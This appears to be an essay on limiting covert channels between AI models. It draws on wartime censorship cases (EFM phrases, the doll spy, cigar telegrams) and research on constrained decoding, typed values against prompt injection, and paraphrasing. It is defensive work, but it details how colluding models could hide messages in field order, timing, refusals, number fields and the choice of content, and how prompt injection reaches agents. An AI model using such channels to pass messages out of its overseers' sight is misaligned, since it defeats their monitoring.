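The main problem for correspondents was the lack of suitable sentences. The field card had none for a soldier who had lost a leg or was not expected to recover. Ransom Center Magazine cites the literary scholar Paul Fussell, who wrote of the card's "implicit optimism", since even a wounded man could report only that he was going on well or hoped to leave hospital soon. A card from a healthy soldier did not show whether he was resting or under fire.

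EFM phrases covered more situations, but not all of them. Hansard (1944) records that in March 1944 a member of Parliament complained that the list had no phrase for "I am going to have a baby". The Postmaster-General replied that nobody had asked for one in nearly three years, and offered to add it at the next revision if there was enough demand. Until then, an expectant mother had to send the news another way, such as by ordinary letter telegram, which the War Secretary said took about as long as an EFM to reach the Mediterranean.

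Numbers also made mistakes harder to notice, because phrase lists and code books save words by removing the redundancy that helps a reader spot an error. A wrong letter in ordinary prose is often obvious, but 85 meant "Son born" and 86 meant "Daughter born", so a single wrong digit could produce a believable but false announcement. Bellovin describes a merchant named Primrose who used a private code in which BAY meant "I have bought". The telegraph delivered it as "buy", his agent bought wool, and Primrose lost $20,000.

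The ban on codes forced businesses to pay for longer telegrams or wait. A member of Parliament who raised the British ban in October 1939 spoke of "considerable dissatisfaction" and asked the government to at least allow coded addresses. The minister acknowledged the inconvenience but refused. French censors held up a growing number of cables from New York because American senders had used codes that were not on the approved list. A firm that traded with several countries had to keep track of which codebooks each country accepted.

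American broadcasters gave up popular programmes. Price later estimated that losing street interviews alone had cost stations tens of millions of dollars during the war, though extra war-related advertising more than made up for it. The bans also affected chess players, knitters and people who wanted to wire flowers abroad, hardly any of whom can have been spies, and who got nothing in return.

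## Restricting the format of AI outputs

Developers can make an AI model fill in a fixed form, much as the Post Office made senders choose from numbered phrases. They usually do this so that another program can read the output, but a form also limits how much the model can hide in it.

### Schemas and constrained decoding

A schema describes the form of an output. Developers often write schemas for JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, a schema typically specifies the fields' names and types, which fields the model must include, and whether it may add others. A value can be free text, a number, a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list.

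A model instructed to follow a schema may still break it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that open models produced the right format 56% of the time with instructions alone. This rose to 92% with constrained decoding, which blocks any token (a word or part of a word) that would break the schema. Anthropic uses constrained decoding to guarantee that Claude's responses will match a schema, according to the company's *Structured outputs*.

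Suppose a model is filling in the status field of a delivery report, and the field allows only "normal", "delayed", "failed" or "unknown". For simplicity, assume each value is a single token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| delayed | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| failed | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| normal | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| unknown | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0 |

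The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero. The four allowed tokens then add up to only 0.80, so it divides each of them by 0.80 to bring the total back to 1. It picks one of the four according to the new probabilities and moves on to the next token. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the step as

P′(s) = P(s) / Z for an allowed token s, and 0 for any other,

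where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. After the status, the schema may allow only a closing quotation mark, which leaves the model no choice at all.

Blocking tokens still leaves the model a choice among the allowed values, so it can signal by writing "delayed" instead of "failed". Valid JSON can also hold as much text as a letter if one of its fields accepts free text. The amount of hidden information an output can carry therefore depends on how tightly the schema limits the values.

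According to Google Cloud, schemas for Claude models cannot limit the size of a number or the length of a text. A developer who wants a score from 0 to 100 has to list all 101 values or have a program reject anything outside the range. Without an upper limit, a model could write a number hundreds of digits long, enough to encode a paragraph.

### The capacity of a form

Suppose the delivery report has three fields: one of four statuses, a yes or no for whether a person should look at it, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence. There are 4 × 2 × 101 = 808 possible reports, so each can carry at most log₂ 808 ≈ 9.7 bits, close to the 9.3 bits of the Field Service Post Card. Both limits cover the open and hidden content together.

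*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes enforcing such a limit with a simple program that checks the model's output, passes on permitted values and rejects everything else. As with Willie's standard forms, the limit holds whatever secret code the model uses, even if an attacker is instructing the model.

Suppose the developer also lets the AI write a comment of up to 200 characters. Roger and Greenblatt measured a little over 0.6 bits of choice per character in Llama 2's answers. At that rate, a 200-character comment would add about 120 bits.

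| Form | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|
| Three fields, with the score in steps of ten | 6.5 bits |
| Three fields | 9.7 bits |
| Three fields and a comment in the model's normal style | 130 bits |
| Three fields and a comment of any 200 keyboard characters | 1,320 bits |

The third figure is an estimate, because other models and subjects will have different rates. The last is an upper limit, but a sender could reach it only by writing gibberish, which would look suspicious. In either case, the comment accounts for most of the form's capacity. Making the score coarser cuts capacity by about 3 bits, while removing the comment cuts it by at least 120.

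Even without the comment, a defender also has to limit the number of reports, since 14 of them could carry a 128-bit key.

### Freedoms that a schema leaves

The 9.7 bits cover only the values. A message can differ in other ways that the schema allows, and *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies many opportunities for covert signals in such small choices. In its example, an agent reporting on a queue of tasks can use either of two names for the same action and put the fields in any order. A checking program replaces each name with a standard one and puts the fields in a fixed order, so all these versions come out the same.

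| Freedom | Example | Canonical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order of fields | Score before or after status | Always use the same order |
| Equivalent values | Two names for one action | Allow one name for each action |
| Spare digits | 70, 70.0 or 70.00 | Round to a fixed number of places |
| Optional fields | Leaving a field out or writing "none" | Require every field |
| Length | Extra spaces, or a list with empty entries | Fix the spacing and the number of entries |
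| Timing | Reporting now or in a minute | Send one report per task at a set time |
| Refusal | Declining in one wording or another | Replace every failure with one fixed message |

The order of three fields can carry 2.6 bits, just as the order of three telegrams can. A program can apply most of these rules by reading the values and writing a new message, as with a rebuilt document. The rule on equivalent values takes more thought, because someone has to know which values have the same effect.

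Refusals are easy to overlook. Vercel's *Anthropic Messages Structured Outputs with AI Gateway* tells developers to check for refusals, errors and answers cut off at the length limit before they read the result, because the schema applies only to completed responses. A program that forwards a refusal in the model's own words lets through free text, which can carry hidden messages just as the free-text comment could. If the program instead sends the same fixed message for every failure, it adds only one possible outcome to the 808, or about 0.002 bits.

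An otherwise strict design can also leave timing uncontrolled. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) states that its formal guarantee does not cover timing, the length of network packets or what an observer can infer from the order of an agent's actions.

### Whether strict formats lower accuracy

A fixed output format is of little use if it makes the model worse at its task. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats can worsen performance on tasks that need reasoning but improve it on classification, where a list of permitted answers prevents some mistakes. Later experiments explain much of the difference.

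Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 hard maths problems and varied only the output format. The simplest format had only an answer field. The next added a reasoning field, and the most detailed asked for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of each step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs except for the last Sonnet figure.

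| Output | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 92 | 86 | 56 | 59 |
| Answer only | 92 | 90 | 17 | 54 |
| Reasoning and answer | 96 | 90 | 59 | 58 |
| Detailed form | 93 | 55 | 42 | 36 |

GPT-4o's score dropped sharply when the output format left no room for reasoning, and adding one field restored it. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer directly to another program, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

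The detailed form hurt performance in different ways. Haiku often reached its token limit, and most of its loss disappeared when Fan quadrupled the limit. GPT-4o-mini never reached its limit, and its score did not recover. Sonnet seemed unaffected, but two later reruns of its detailed form gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in how Anthropic was serving the model, since the other Sonnet scores stayed the same. Fan may be right, but the reruns weaken the evidence that strong models can handle any form. On harder competition problems, the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

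Lee and colleagues compared ten models and four formats, using simpler schemas. All six open models did worse on average with the formats. Three of the four commercial models, including Haiku 4.5, did no worse on average when told to use a format. This fits Fan's results, where Haiku also did well with a simple form.

In the open models, the instruction to use a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking tokens lowered it by only another 1.6. Accuracy fell most on questions where the format made an answer much shorter or longer than the model's free-text answer. But GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model, lost 59 points on maths when constrained decoding restricted it to XML, another data format. It filled the fields with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem.

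The most recent study, by Nguyen and colleagues in October 2026, supports the view that blocking tokens is mostly harmless. It includes a proof that if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning stay the same, and the schema allows the correct answer, dividing by Z never lowers that answer's probability. In the delivery example, if "failed" is correct, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

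The experiments covered eleven open models. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the schema allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Limiting the values in this way improved accuracy by up to 17.4%, whereas enforcing only the format helped less. This is encouraging for a defender, because limits on the values also reduce a form's capacity for hidden messages. But the valid answers to such a puzzle are easy to describe in advance, and the authors note that they tested only fairly simple forms.

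The proof also shows that a form can fail badly when the correct answer is not on its list. The model cannot give that answer, just as a soldier who had lost a leg had no suitable sentence on his card. Adding "none of these" to the four statuses would increase the information the answer can carry by about 0.3 bits. A form that looks complete can still contain a wrong answer, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models may produce a "wrong answer, valid schema".

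### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Letting the model reason freely before it fills in the form recovers most of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues had open models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second pass. This significantly improved accuracy over writing directly in the format in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 percentage points, and the method used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think privately before writing a single formatted answer produced a larger average gain of 9.2 points, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 combinations.

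Fan found much the same. When the models reasoned before answering, Haiku's score rose from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37% to 57%, compared with 89% and 60% in free text. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a very small model answered 15% of school maths problems both correctly and in the right format, and 39% when it wrote a free draft first.

However, the draft is a problem for the defender because it is the kind of free text the form was supposed to replace. At the Llama rate, a 2,000-character draft contains about 1,200 bits of choice. The 9.7-bit limit applies only if the receiver sees the form but never the draft.

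This is easy to get wrong when the reasoning is a field in the form, as in some tests by Fan and by Nguyen and colleagues, because a program then has to delete that field before it passes the report on. If a second model converts the draft into the form, it reads everything in the draft, including any hidden message, but it can pass on only 9.7 bits. The developer should then clear the second model's memory so that it can't use the hidden message in a later task where it writes freely. Hidden messages could also reach another model if it is trained on the drafts.

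If the overseer keeps the drafts for study and a second model monitors them, that model's verdict should go through a form too.

Discarding the draft after the model answers does not prevent encoded reasoning, because the model uses that reasoning while it is still writing. Preventing it would require paraphrasing the draft as the model writes it.

### Typed values against planted instructions

Security researchers already use forms for a related purpose. AI agents read emails, web pages and product reviews, and attackers can plant instructions in these texts, which is called prompt injection. For example, a bug report might end with a request to add a malicious file, and an agent that fixes bugs might add it.

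In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, so that the one that reads the untrusted text can't take actions and the one that takes actions never receives the text. This is safe, but it doesn't work when the right action depends on what the text says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the reading model pass on typed values: whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, and items from a fixed list. None of these can contain a sentence that the acting model could follow as an instruction.

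They built three such agents and compared each with an undefended version:

- The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how favourable it was and one for how relevant.
- The calendar agent received a list of standard time slots in place of the other person's emails.
- The bug-fixing agent received the category of the bug, the likely difficulty of the fix, and the files and line numbers to look at.

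| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | With typed values | Tasks completed without an attack | With typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The shopping and calendar agents completed as many tasks as before, because a few numbers or times held all they needed from the text. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the explanations in bug reports, which a category and a line number cannot replace. Designing that form also took considerable testing.

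Each test used only one planted instruction, so the zeros alone are modest evidence. The design is more convincing, because the acting model never sees the attacker's words, however the attacker phrases them. False information can still get through. For example, a fake review can get a score of 10, and a misleading bug report can send the agent to the wrong file.

The protection is also much weaker if the two models are cooperating. A planted instruction has to work on an honest receiver that doesn't know any code, whereas the receiver of a covert message knows the code in advance. Two scores from 0 to 10 can carry 6.9 bits per review. If the bug-fixing agent works on a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, its choice of a file, a range of lines and one of the eight roles describing why the passage matters can carry about 33 bits. Four such entries are enough for a 128-bit key. Jacob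 and colleagues keep lists short to prevent a receiver from decoding a message from them, but a short list of large numbers can still carry a lot of information.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, takes capacity into account directly. It labels each piece of data with its type and how far it can be trusted. It ranks the types by capacity, with a yes or no lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. A developer can then block free text from an untrusted email but let a yes or no from the same email affect an important action, because the sender's influence is limited to 1 bit. That bit can still do harm if it determines whether the system pays an invoice.

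With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every planted instruction in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. When Costa and colleagues switched the rules off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent when both used GPT-4o, because it could hide untrusted text from the main model and so had to block fewer actions.

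### Tasks that do not fit a form

These designs work because someone knows in advance what the receiver will need. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts this limit and recommends agents that can do only certain kinds of task, arguing that general-purpose agents built on the language models of the time were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

Some tasks, such as writing computer code, cannot be restricted to a fixed form. A decoder can block any token that would break the rules of a programming language, but countless valid programs do the same job. A strict coding style would rule out some of them, but no list can contain every program that a customer might need.

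Advice is similarly hard to fit into a form. A form can show whether a patient should see a doctor today, but the patient may also need to know why, what to watch for and how the advice applies given their other illnesses. Those details depend on the person, so the form would need a comment box, which would then determine how much hidden information the form could carry.

Research is the least suited to a fixed form, because the most valuable result may be one that nobody thought to include. A model could use 1 bit to report whether an experiment confirmed a hypothesis, but not to propose a better hypothesis or explain why the experiment was flawed.

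Developers can still use forms for decisions about such work. In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing system, a planning model that has never seen the untrusted report writes three repair plans in ordinary prose. A model that has read the report then chooses the best plan and returns only its number. That number can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, even though the plan may be several paragraphs long.

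## Messages carried by the meaning itself

When a message doesn't fit a form, the receiver has to get content that the sender chose. The case that rewriting can never make such content completely safe has three premises:

1. The rewriter must keep what the legitimate reader needs.
2. The sender can choose among several acceptable contents and let the choice carry a signal.
3. A rewriter that keeps the content keeps the choice.

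If all three hold, no rewriting that preserves the meaning can remove every signal.

Canonicalization stops Alice from choosing among texts with the same meaning, but she can still choose which meaning to send. If she could believably send any of M pieces of news, each becomes a different standard text, and Bob can tell these texts apart because he has to be able to read them. Her choice can therefore send him log₂ M bits, or 3 bits if there are eight believable pieces of family news.

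Even a perfect paraphraser would leave the same 3 bits, which is why the meaning signals in the loan experiment survived aggressive rewording 95–100% of the time. Researchers call such a channel "supraliminal", meaning that the warden can see what carries the message but can't change it. The subject of a picture, for example, survives heavy added noise. Anderson likewise concluded in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that with some kinds of cover text, even a warden who alters messages cannot always stop hidden communication.

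The conclusion doesn't establish how much hidden information gets through or whether anyone will notice. If only one answer is acceptable, as with a sum, M is 1 and the sender has no choice of content.

### Dolls and warships

Velvalee Dickinson sold dolls to wealthy collectors in New York. In the first half of 1942 she sent five letters to an address in Buenos Aires to tell Japan about damaged American warships. The FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman* describes the first letter, which mentioned a "wonderful doll hospital" where the writer had left three "Old English dolls" for repairs. FBI cryptographers concluded that the hospital meant a shipyard and the dolls probably meant three warships.

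A censor could have changed this to "Three antique dolls from England are being mended at an excellent workshop." The new sentence would still have included the number, the type and the repairs, because the letter has no news without them.

Another letter described a Siamese temple dancer doll, "tore in the middle" but now repaired, and a plain doll that the writer was turning into a second dancer. The FBI took this to mean that a torpedoed aircraft carrier was back in service and that a shipyard was converting an ordinary warship into a second carrier. Changing "tore in the middle" to "ripped at the waist" would have removed the echo of "torpedoed" but kept the references to damage and repair.

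Readings like these need some caution, because an imaginative reader can match almost any doll to some ship. But one letter described a doll under repair in Seattle, and naval authorities confirmed that a ship damaged at Pearl Harbor had been in the nearby Puget Sound yard at the time. Dickinson later admitted that the dolls' names stood for types of warship. According to Cascade PBS's *Mossback's Northwest* (2025), the codebreaker Elizebeth Friedman, whom the authorities consulted after the arrest, called the method "jargon code". In such a code, common words stand for other things.

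The first letter's odd content made censors suspicious. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* adds that the authorities were watching mail to Argentina closely because of the country's fascist leanings. The other four letters were discovered because the post office returned them, marked "Address Unknown", to the women whose names Dickinson had put on the envelopes. The women, who were her customers, said the signatures looked like theirs but that they had not written the letters.

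One of the women suspected Dickinson. The FBI then matched the typing to Dickinson's typewriter and to typewriters at hotels where she had stayed, and traced some of her $100 bills to Japanese official sources. Agents arrested her in January 1944, nearly two years after the FBI learned of the first letter.

Rewriting could have made this investigation harder. If a censor had retyped the letters, the copies would have kept the news about the ships but lost the forged signatures and the marks of the typewriters. Rewording might also have removed a clue, the odd phrase "Distroyed YOUR" in one letter's sentence about a Mr. Shaw, who had been ill but would soon be back at work. The destroyer *Shaw*, which had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor, was about to rejoin the fleet.

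### Cigars and tinned fish

In 1915 two German agents, Janssen and Roos, posed as cigar salesmen in Britain and telegraphed orders from naval ports to Dierks, a firm in The Hague. The Taranaki Daily News article *German Spies* (1920), which summarises a London newspaper's account, explains that "Coronas" meant battleships, "Havanas" meant light cruisers, and a thousand cigars stood for one ship.

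Suppose an order names three brands and asks for 0 to 15,000 of each, in whole thousands. There are 16³ = 4,096 possible orders, so each can carry 12 bits. A censor could change "Please send 3,000 Coronas" to "Three thousand Coronas required" without removing any of those bits. If he changed the brand or the number, an honest supplier would send the wrong goods.

The orders attracted attention because sailors did not usually smoke cigars. When questioned, the two men contradicted each other, and the prosecution showed that Dierks had the same address as the German secret service in Holland.

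Ludovico Hurwitz y Zender, a Peruvian businessman, sent five telegrams from Glasgow to Oslo in the same year that appeared to be orders for tinned fish. *Something fishy about that Peruvian in Glasgow* (Davies, 1997) quotes from the report by MI5, the British security service. An expert in the fish trade said the orders were "out of season, in wrong quantities and packings". Enquiries in Peru found that the firm Hurwitz claimed to represent had no standing or credit. In Norway, an agent followed the man who received the telegrams and saw him deliver a large envelope to the German ambassador's house. The deciphered telegrams contained true information about ships in the Firth of Forth.

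MI5 also noticed that the wording "varied suspiciously" from one telegram to the next. Davies does not say whether the code was in the wording or in the goods ordered. If it was in the goods, a censor who rewrote every order in standard wording would have removed the suspicious variation but still passed on the message.

All three senders had to invent business or gossip to fit the ships they wanted to report, and their inventions were unconvincing. An established tobacconist who supplied naval officers could have sent similar orders with much less risk. Spies like that are less likely to appear in the records, so these cases probably make implausible content look like a more reliable warning than it was.

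### Prisoners' letters home

British prisoners of war in Germany used a code from MI9, the British intelligence agency that helped prisoners escape. According to NPR's *World War II Code Is Broken, Decades After POW Used It* (2013), John Pryor, a naval officer captured at Dunkirk, wrote letters to his family in Cornwall that contained hidden requests for maps, German money and identity papers. They also contained hidden reports on munitions dumps and lost submarines.

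Pryor's code was in the wording, unlike Dickinson's. The University of Plymouth's *John Pryor Letter* explains that it depended on particular words in particular positions, some of which triggered an alphabetical sequence. NPR describes the details differently, but in both accounts the message depended on the exact words and their order.

In one passage, Pryor says he is pleased to have two letters about his cousin's "latest event" and remarks how happy the cousin must be. The passage hid information about a submarine, HMS *Undine*. A German censor could have rewritten it as "Thank you both for writing about my cousin. He must be delighted." The family would have received the same news, but British intelligence would have lost the information about the submarine, even if the censor suspected nothing.

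German censors let the prisoners' coded letters through. The letters were addressed to real families and contained nothing obviously false, but they were a little stilted, and intelligence officials warned relatives that some would "read a little strangely". British intelligence recognised a coded letter by certain words or an underlined signature, so a clerk who copied every word but left out the underlining might have kept them from noticing the code.

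Pryor later forgot the full code. Several attempts to read the letters failed before David McMullan, a mathematician at Plymouth, worked out the code about 70 years after the war, using the little that people still knew about MI9's codes. Unlike a German censor, these later readers already knew that the letters contained messages.

Other prisoners hid messages in the object they were sending. The National Archives' *Secret letter sent to British Secret Services* shows a photograph from 1942 with notes on tracing paper, which the guards missed, between the print and its backing. Putting the print on a new backing would have removed the notes, but rewording the accompanying letter would not have.

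In these few cases, rewording would have helped most against the prisoners, whom inspection failed to catch, and least against Dickinson and the cigar salesmen, whom other checks exposed.

### Sending less than the sender wrote

One objection to the first premise is that readers need much less than senders write, so a rewriter could keep only what is relevant to the reader's question, as Roger and Greenblatt's context-aware paraphraser did.

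If one of the cigar orders had also mentioned the weather and the salesman's hotel, this would have removed both remarks and any signal in them. It would have kept the brands and quantities, because the supplier asked for them, and with them all 12 bits.

The rewriter would also remove useful things that the reader didn't know to ask about. A remark that a rival was selling the same cigars more cheaply might matter more to the supplier than the order itself. Personal letters are even harder to rewrite, since people often write them without a particular question to answer. Dickinson's letters were written to look like gossip between doll collectors, so every doll in them was relevant.

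Summarising can remove more of the hidden message. Suppose the order is for 3,000 Coronas, 4,000 Havanas and 10,000 of a third brand, and the summary reads "He wants 17,000 cigars." The total can take only 46 values, from none to 45,000, so at most 5.5 bits get through. The Hague would learn that 17 ships were in port but not how many were battleships. However, an honest supplier could not fill the order without knowing the brands. If the summary were only "He has placed an order", it could carry almost no signal, but it would also be almost useless to the supplier.

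A summary also depends on what the sender chose to mention. If Alice needs to send only one bit, she can write the whole letter about one of two subjects. Bob can then learn which subject she chose from any summary that lets an honest reader know what the letter is about.

### Checking what the sender reports

The second premise fails if the facts determine what the sender says. An honest salesman's order depends on what his customers want, and an honest collector can report only the dolls she owns. If an overseer checks every statement and removes the false ones, Alice can no longer invent news to fit her message.

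This would have stopped the cigar orders and probably most of the doll letters. It would also remove honest statements that nobody can check, such as opinions, forecasts and private family news. The checker also needs expert knowledge, as the fish orders showed.

Even then, Alice can usually choose which truths to report. If she has ten true pieces of news and room for three, she can make 120 different selections, enough to encode 6.9 bits. The overseer could require her to report all ten in a fixed order, but then she is just filling in a form, and someone has to know about all ten to enforce the rule.

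Fact-checking helps most when the sender has to lie to convey the hidden message. It helps much less if the sender knows many true things and needs to send only a little information.

### Replacing the sender's content

The third premise needs a qualification. A rewriter can sometimes replace the content with different content that serves the reader equally well, as censors did when they swapped stamps for others of the same value. The rewriter has to keep only what the reader needs from this particular sender.

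Examples are often replaceable. If a letter explains how to sew up a torn doll using a Siamese dancer doll as the example, a rewriter could use the same plain doll in every such letter. That would remove any signal in the choice of doll, along with whatever made the example useful to the reader, who might own a Siamese dancer with an unusual costume.

The method fails when the detail is the information the reader needs. A collector deciding whether to buy a doll needs to know that it is a Siamese dancer. The rewriter therefore has to distinguish illustrative details from factual ones, and Dickinson presented all the dolls in her letters as factual.

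A trusted party could instead write the whole answer without seeing Alice's version. Nothing she chose could then reach Bob, but the reader would also lose everything that only Alice knew. This works well for questions that the trusted writer can answer as well as Alice, but she isn't needed for those questions.

As a compromise, the trusted writer can prepare a draft and let Alice correct it. Suppose the draft contains three mistakes and the writer accepts only corrections he can verify. Alice can't insert anything false, but she can choose which mistakes to point out, which gives her eight options, enough to send 3 bits. Every option except correcting all three leaves at least one mistake in the answer, so the reader may get a less accurate answer because of her message.

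This kind of rewriting therefore works less well the more the reader depends on the sender's own knowledge and judgement. It works well for routine questions but badly when the sender knows much more than the rewriter.

### When the rewriter knows the code

A censor who knew that Coronas meant battleships could have changed an order from 3,000 to 4,000, making the recipient in The Hague count an extra ship, and left honest merchants' orders unchanged. If he didn't know the code, he would have had to alter the brands and quantities in everyone's orders to be sure of disrupting the signal, which would have made the telegraph useless for trade.

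Knowing the code also lets the rewriter check the result. A German censor with Pryor's code could have changed a few words, decoded the new version and confirmed that the message was gone. Without the code, he would have had to reword much more and still would not have known whether he succeeded. The paraphraser that Anwar and colleagues trained to expose code words had a similar advantage, because its training used the answers of a receiver that knew the code.

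Knowing the codebook helps a censor less when honest people send exactly the same content. If a real tobacconist also orders Coronas from a naval port, the censor can't use the codebook to tell whose order is about ships.

Knowledge of a code goes out of date when the code changes. Dickinson said that the Japanese naval attaché gave her husband the code, instructions and $25,000 in November 1941, though the FBI did not believe that her husband had received them. The FBI had to piece the code together from the letters and from what it knew about ships. If Japan had given her a new list of meanings halfway through, much of that work would have been wasted.

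Britain's wartime Censorship Office had a section that looked for codes and double meanings in letters, including those to and from prisoners. Its *Code Section War History*, held by the National Archives, contains many examples, so it may be a good place to find out how often the section worked out a code early enough to use it.

### Watching what the receiver does

Janssen's order for 3,000 Coronas could match an honest dealer's order word for word. Even a skilled reader could then tell them apart only by what happened afterward. An honest order should lead to a shipment, an invoice and a payment, but Janssen and Roos could not produce one genuine order.

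An overseer can check whether the receiver does what the open message calls for, and look for actions that the message doesn't explain. For example, a fish merchant who receives an order for tinned fish has no obvious business reason to take a large envelope to the German ambassador's house.

Anwar and colleagues make the general argument for this approach. People use hidden messages to achieve a goal, such as escape for Simmons's prisoners, so a message's value must eventually show in the receiver's actions.

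Actions can have innocent explanations too. If a submarine sinks a ship the day after a suspicious letter, the letter may have revealed the ship's location, or the submarine may have found the ship without it. The steganographic gap reduces this uncertainty by comparing the receiver with a reader who lacks the code. For example, if a text secretly contains hints for passing difficult software tests, a receiver who can decode them should pass more often than one who can't. According to Anwar and colleagues, this comparison can detect things that Anthropic's retraining test can't, including signals that survive paraphrasing.

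But the overseer has to be able to watch the receiver. British agents could follow a merchant in neutral Norway but not German naval staff in Berlin. Dickinson's letters came back from Buenos Aires, so they led investigators to her and not to anyone waiting for the news. And once a receiver has acted on a message, the overseer can no longer stop it. Watching can therefore expose a long correspondence, but it helps little if the sender needs to get only one message through.

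A receiver who expects surveillance can also respond as if the cover message were genuine. Dierks could have bought the cigars, shipped them to Portsmouth and accepted the loss. The British would then have had to look for signs that the German navy was acting on the ship counts.
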